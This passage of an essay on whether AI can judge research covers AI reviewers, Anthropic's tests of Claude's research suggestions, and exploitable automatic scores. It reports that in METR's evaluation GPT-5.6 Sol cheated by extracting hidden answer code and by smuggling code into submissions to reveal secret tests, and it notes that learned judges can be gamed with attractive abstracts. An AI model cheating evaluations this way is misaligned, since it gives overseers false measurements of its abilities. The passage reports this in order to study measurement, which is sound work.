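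0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.95) = 33%

The hypothesis is only slightly less likely than before, so it would be premature to drop it. An agent with a good value function over beliefs would run a larger test. Both agents could have paid for one, since they finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent.

The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which noticed many of the faults that the human graders later named. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by qualifying and narrowing their claims, and never started again with a new approach.

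These reviews don show that a reviewer can provide the missing score because, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. It would also be useless for training, which requires a judge that can tell a slightly better failure from a slightly worse one. Tong and colleagues' learning method compares each attempt's reward with the average of its group, so if every attempt gets the same rejection, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing.

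Two papers are very little evidence, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But the grades were not close to the threshold, and a second run of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same failures. Newer models may do better. The study didn't include Claude Fable 5, for example, because Anthropic had limited that model's abilities in AI research.

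Anthropic has tried to measure research judgment directly, in a way that comes close to testing a value function. Its researchers found 129 moments in real work sessions where a person had taken an unhelpful detour. They showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, given the outcome of the session, compared each suggestion with what the person had done. It rated the suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

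People had chosen badly in those moments. In another 127 where the person's choice had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The results therefore show improvement from one model to the next, but not that Claude has better judgment than the researchers. The judge was also a Claude model, and it had to guess what would have followed from a step that nobody took, whereas AlphaZero could test a move in a game by playing it.

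Neither set of results settles how much this matters for the pace of AI research. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never develops good research judgment, people could spend their time setting directions while Claude does the rest. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended questions like theirs.

### Scores that a program can exploit

An automatic score is useful only if the easiest way to raise it is to do the work. METR (2026), which measures the abilities of AI systems, encountered this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated during the tests. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in others it hid code in its intermediate submissions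 that revealed the secret tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
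| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement. METR's tasks are software problems with definite answers, so they should be among the easier kinds of work to score. There would be many more ways to exploit a measure of research quality.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind in their study. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence contradicted them, and they reported negative results. This is encouraging, but nobody was training these agents to please the reviewers. An agent trained on thousands of such reviews would be rewarded for finding whatever the reviewers missed. The judge that Tong and colleagues trained has the same weakness. It reads only titles and abstracts, so a model can score well by writing attractive abstracts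 whether or not the research would work.

Timbers and colleagues' exploiter did something similar in Go when it took advantage of the scoring rule. Their method suggests a check for anyone building a judge of research. Before using the judge for training, its developers could train a second program solely to get high scores from it, then ask experts to read the top-scoring papers. This program would be a counterpart to AlphaStar's exploiters because, although nature has no counter-strategies, a learned judge has weaknesses that a program can search for. Each weakness it found would become a new training example for the judge, but the experts' time would limit how often anyone could repeat the exercise.
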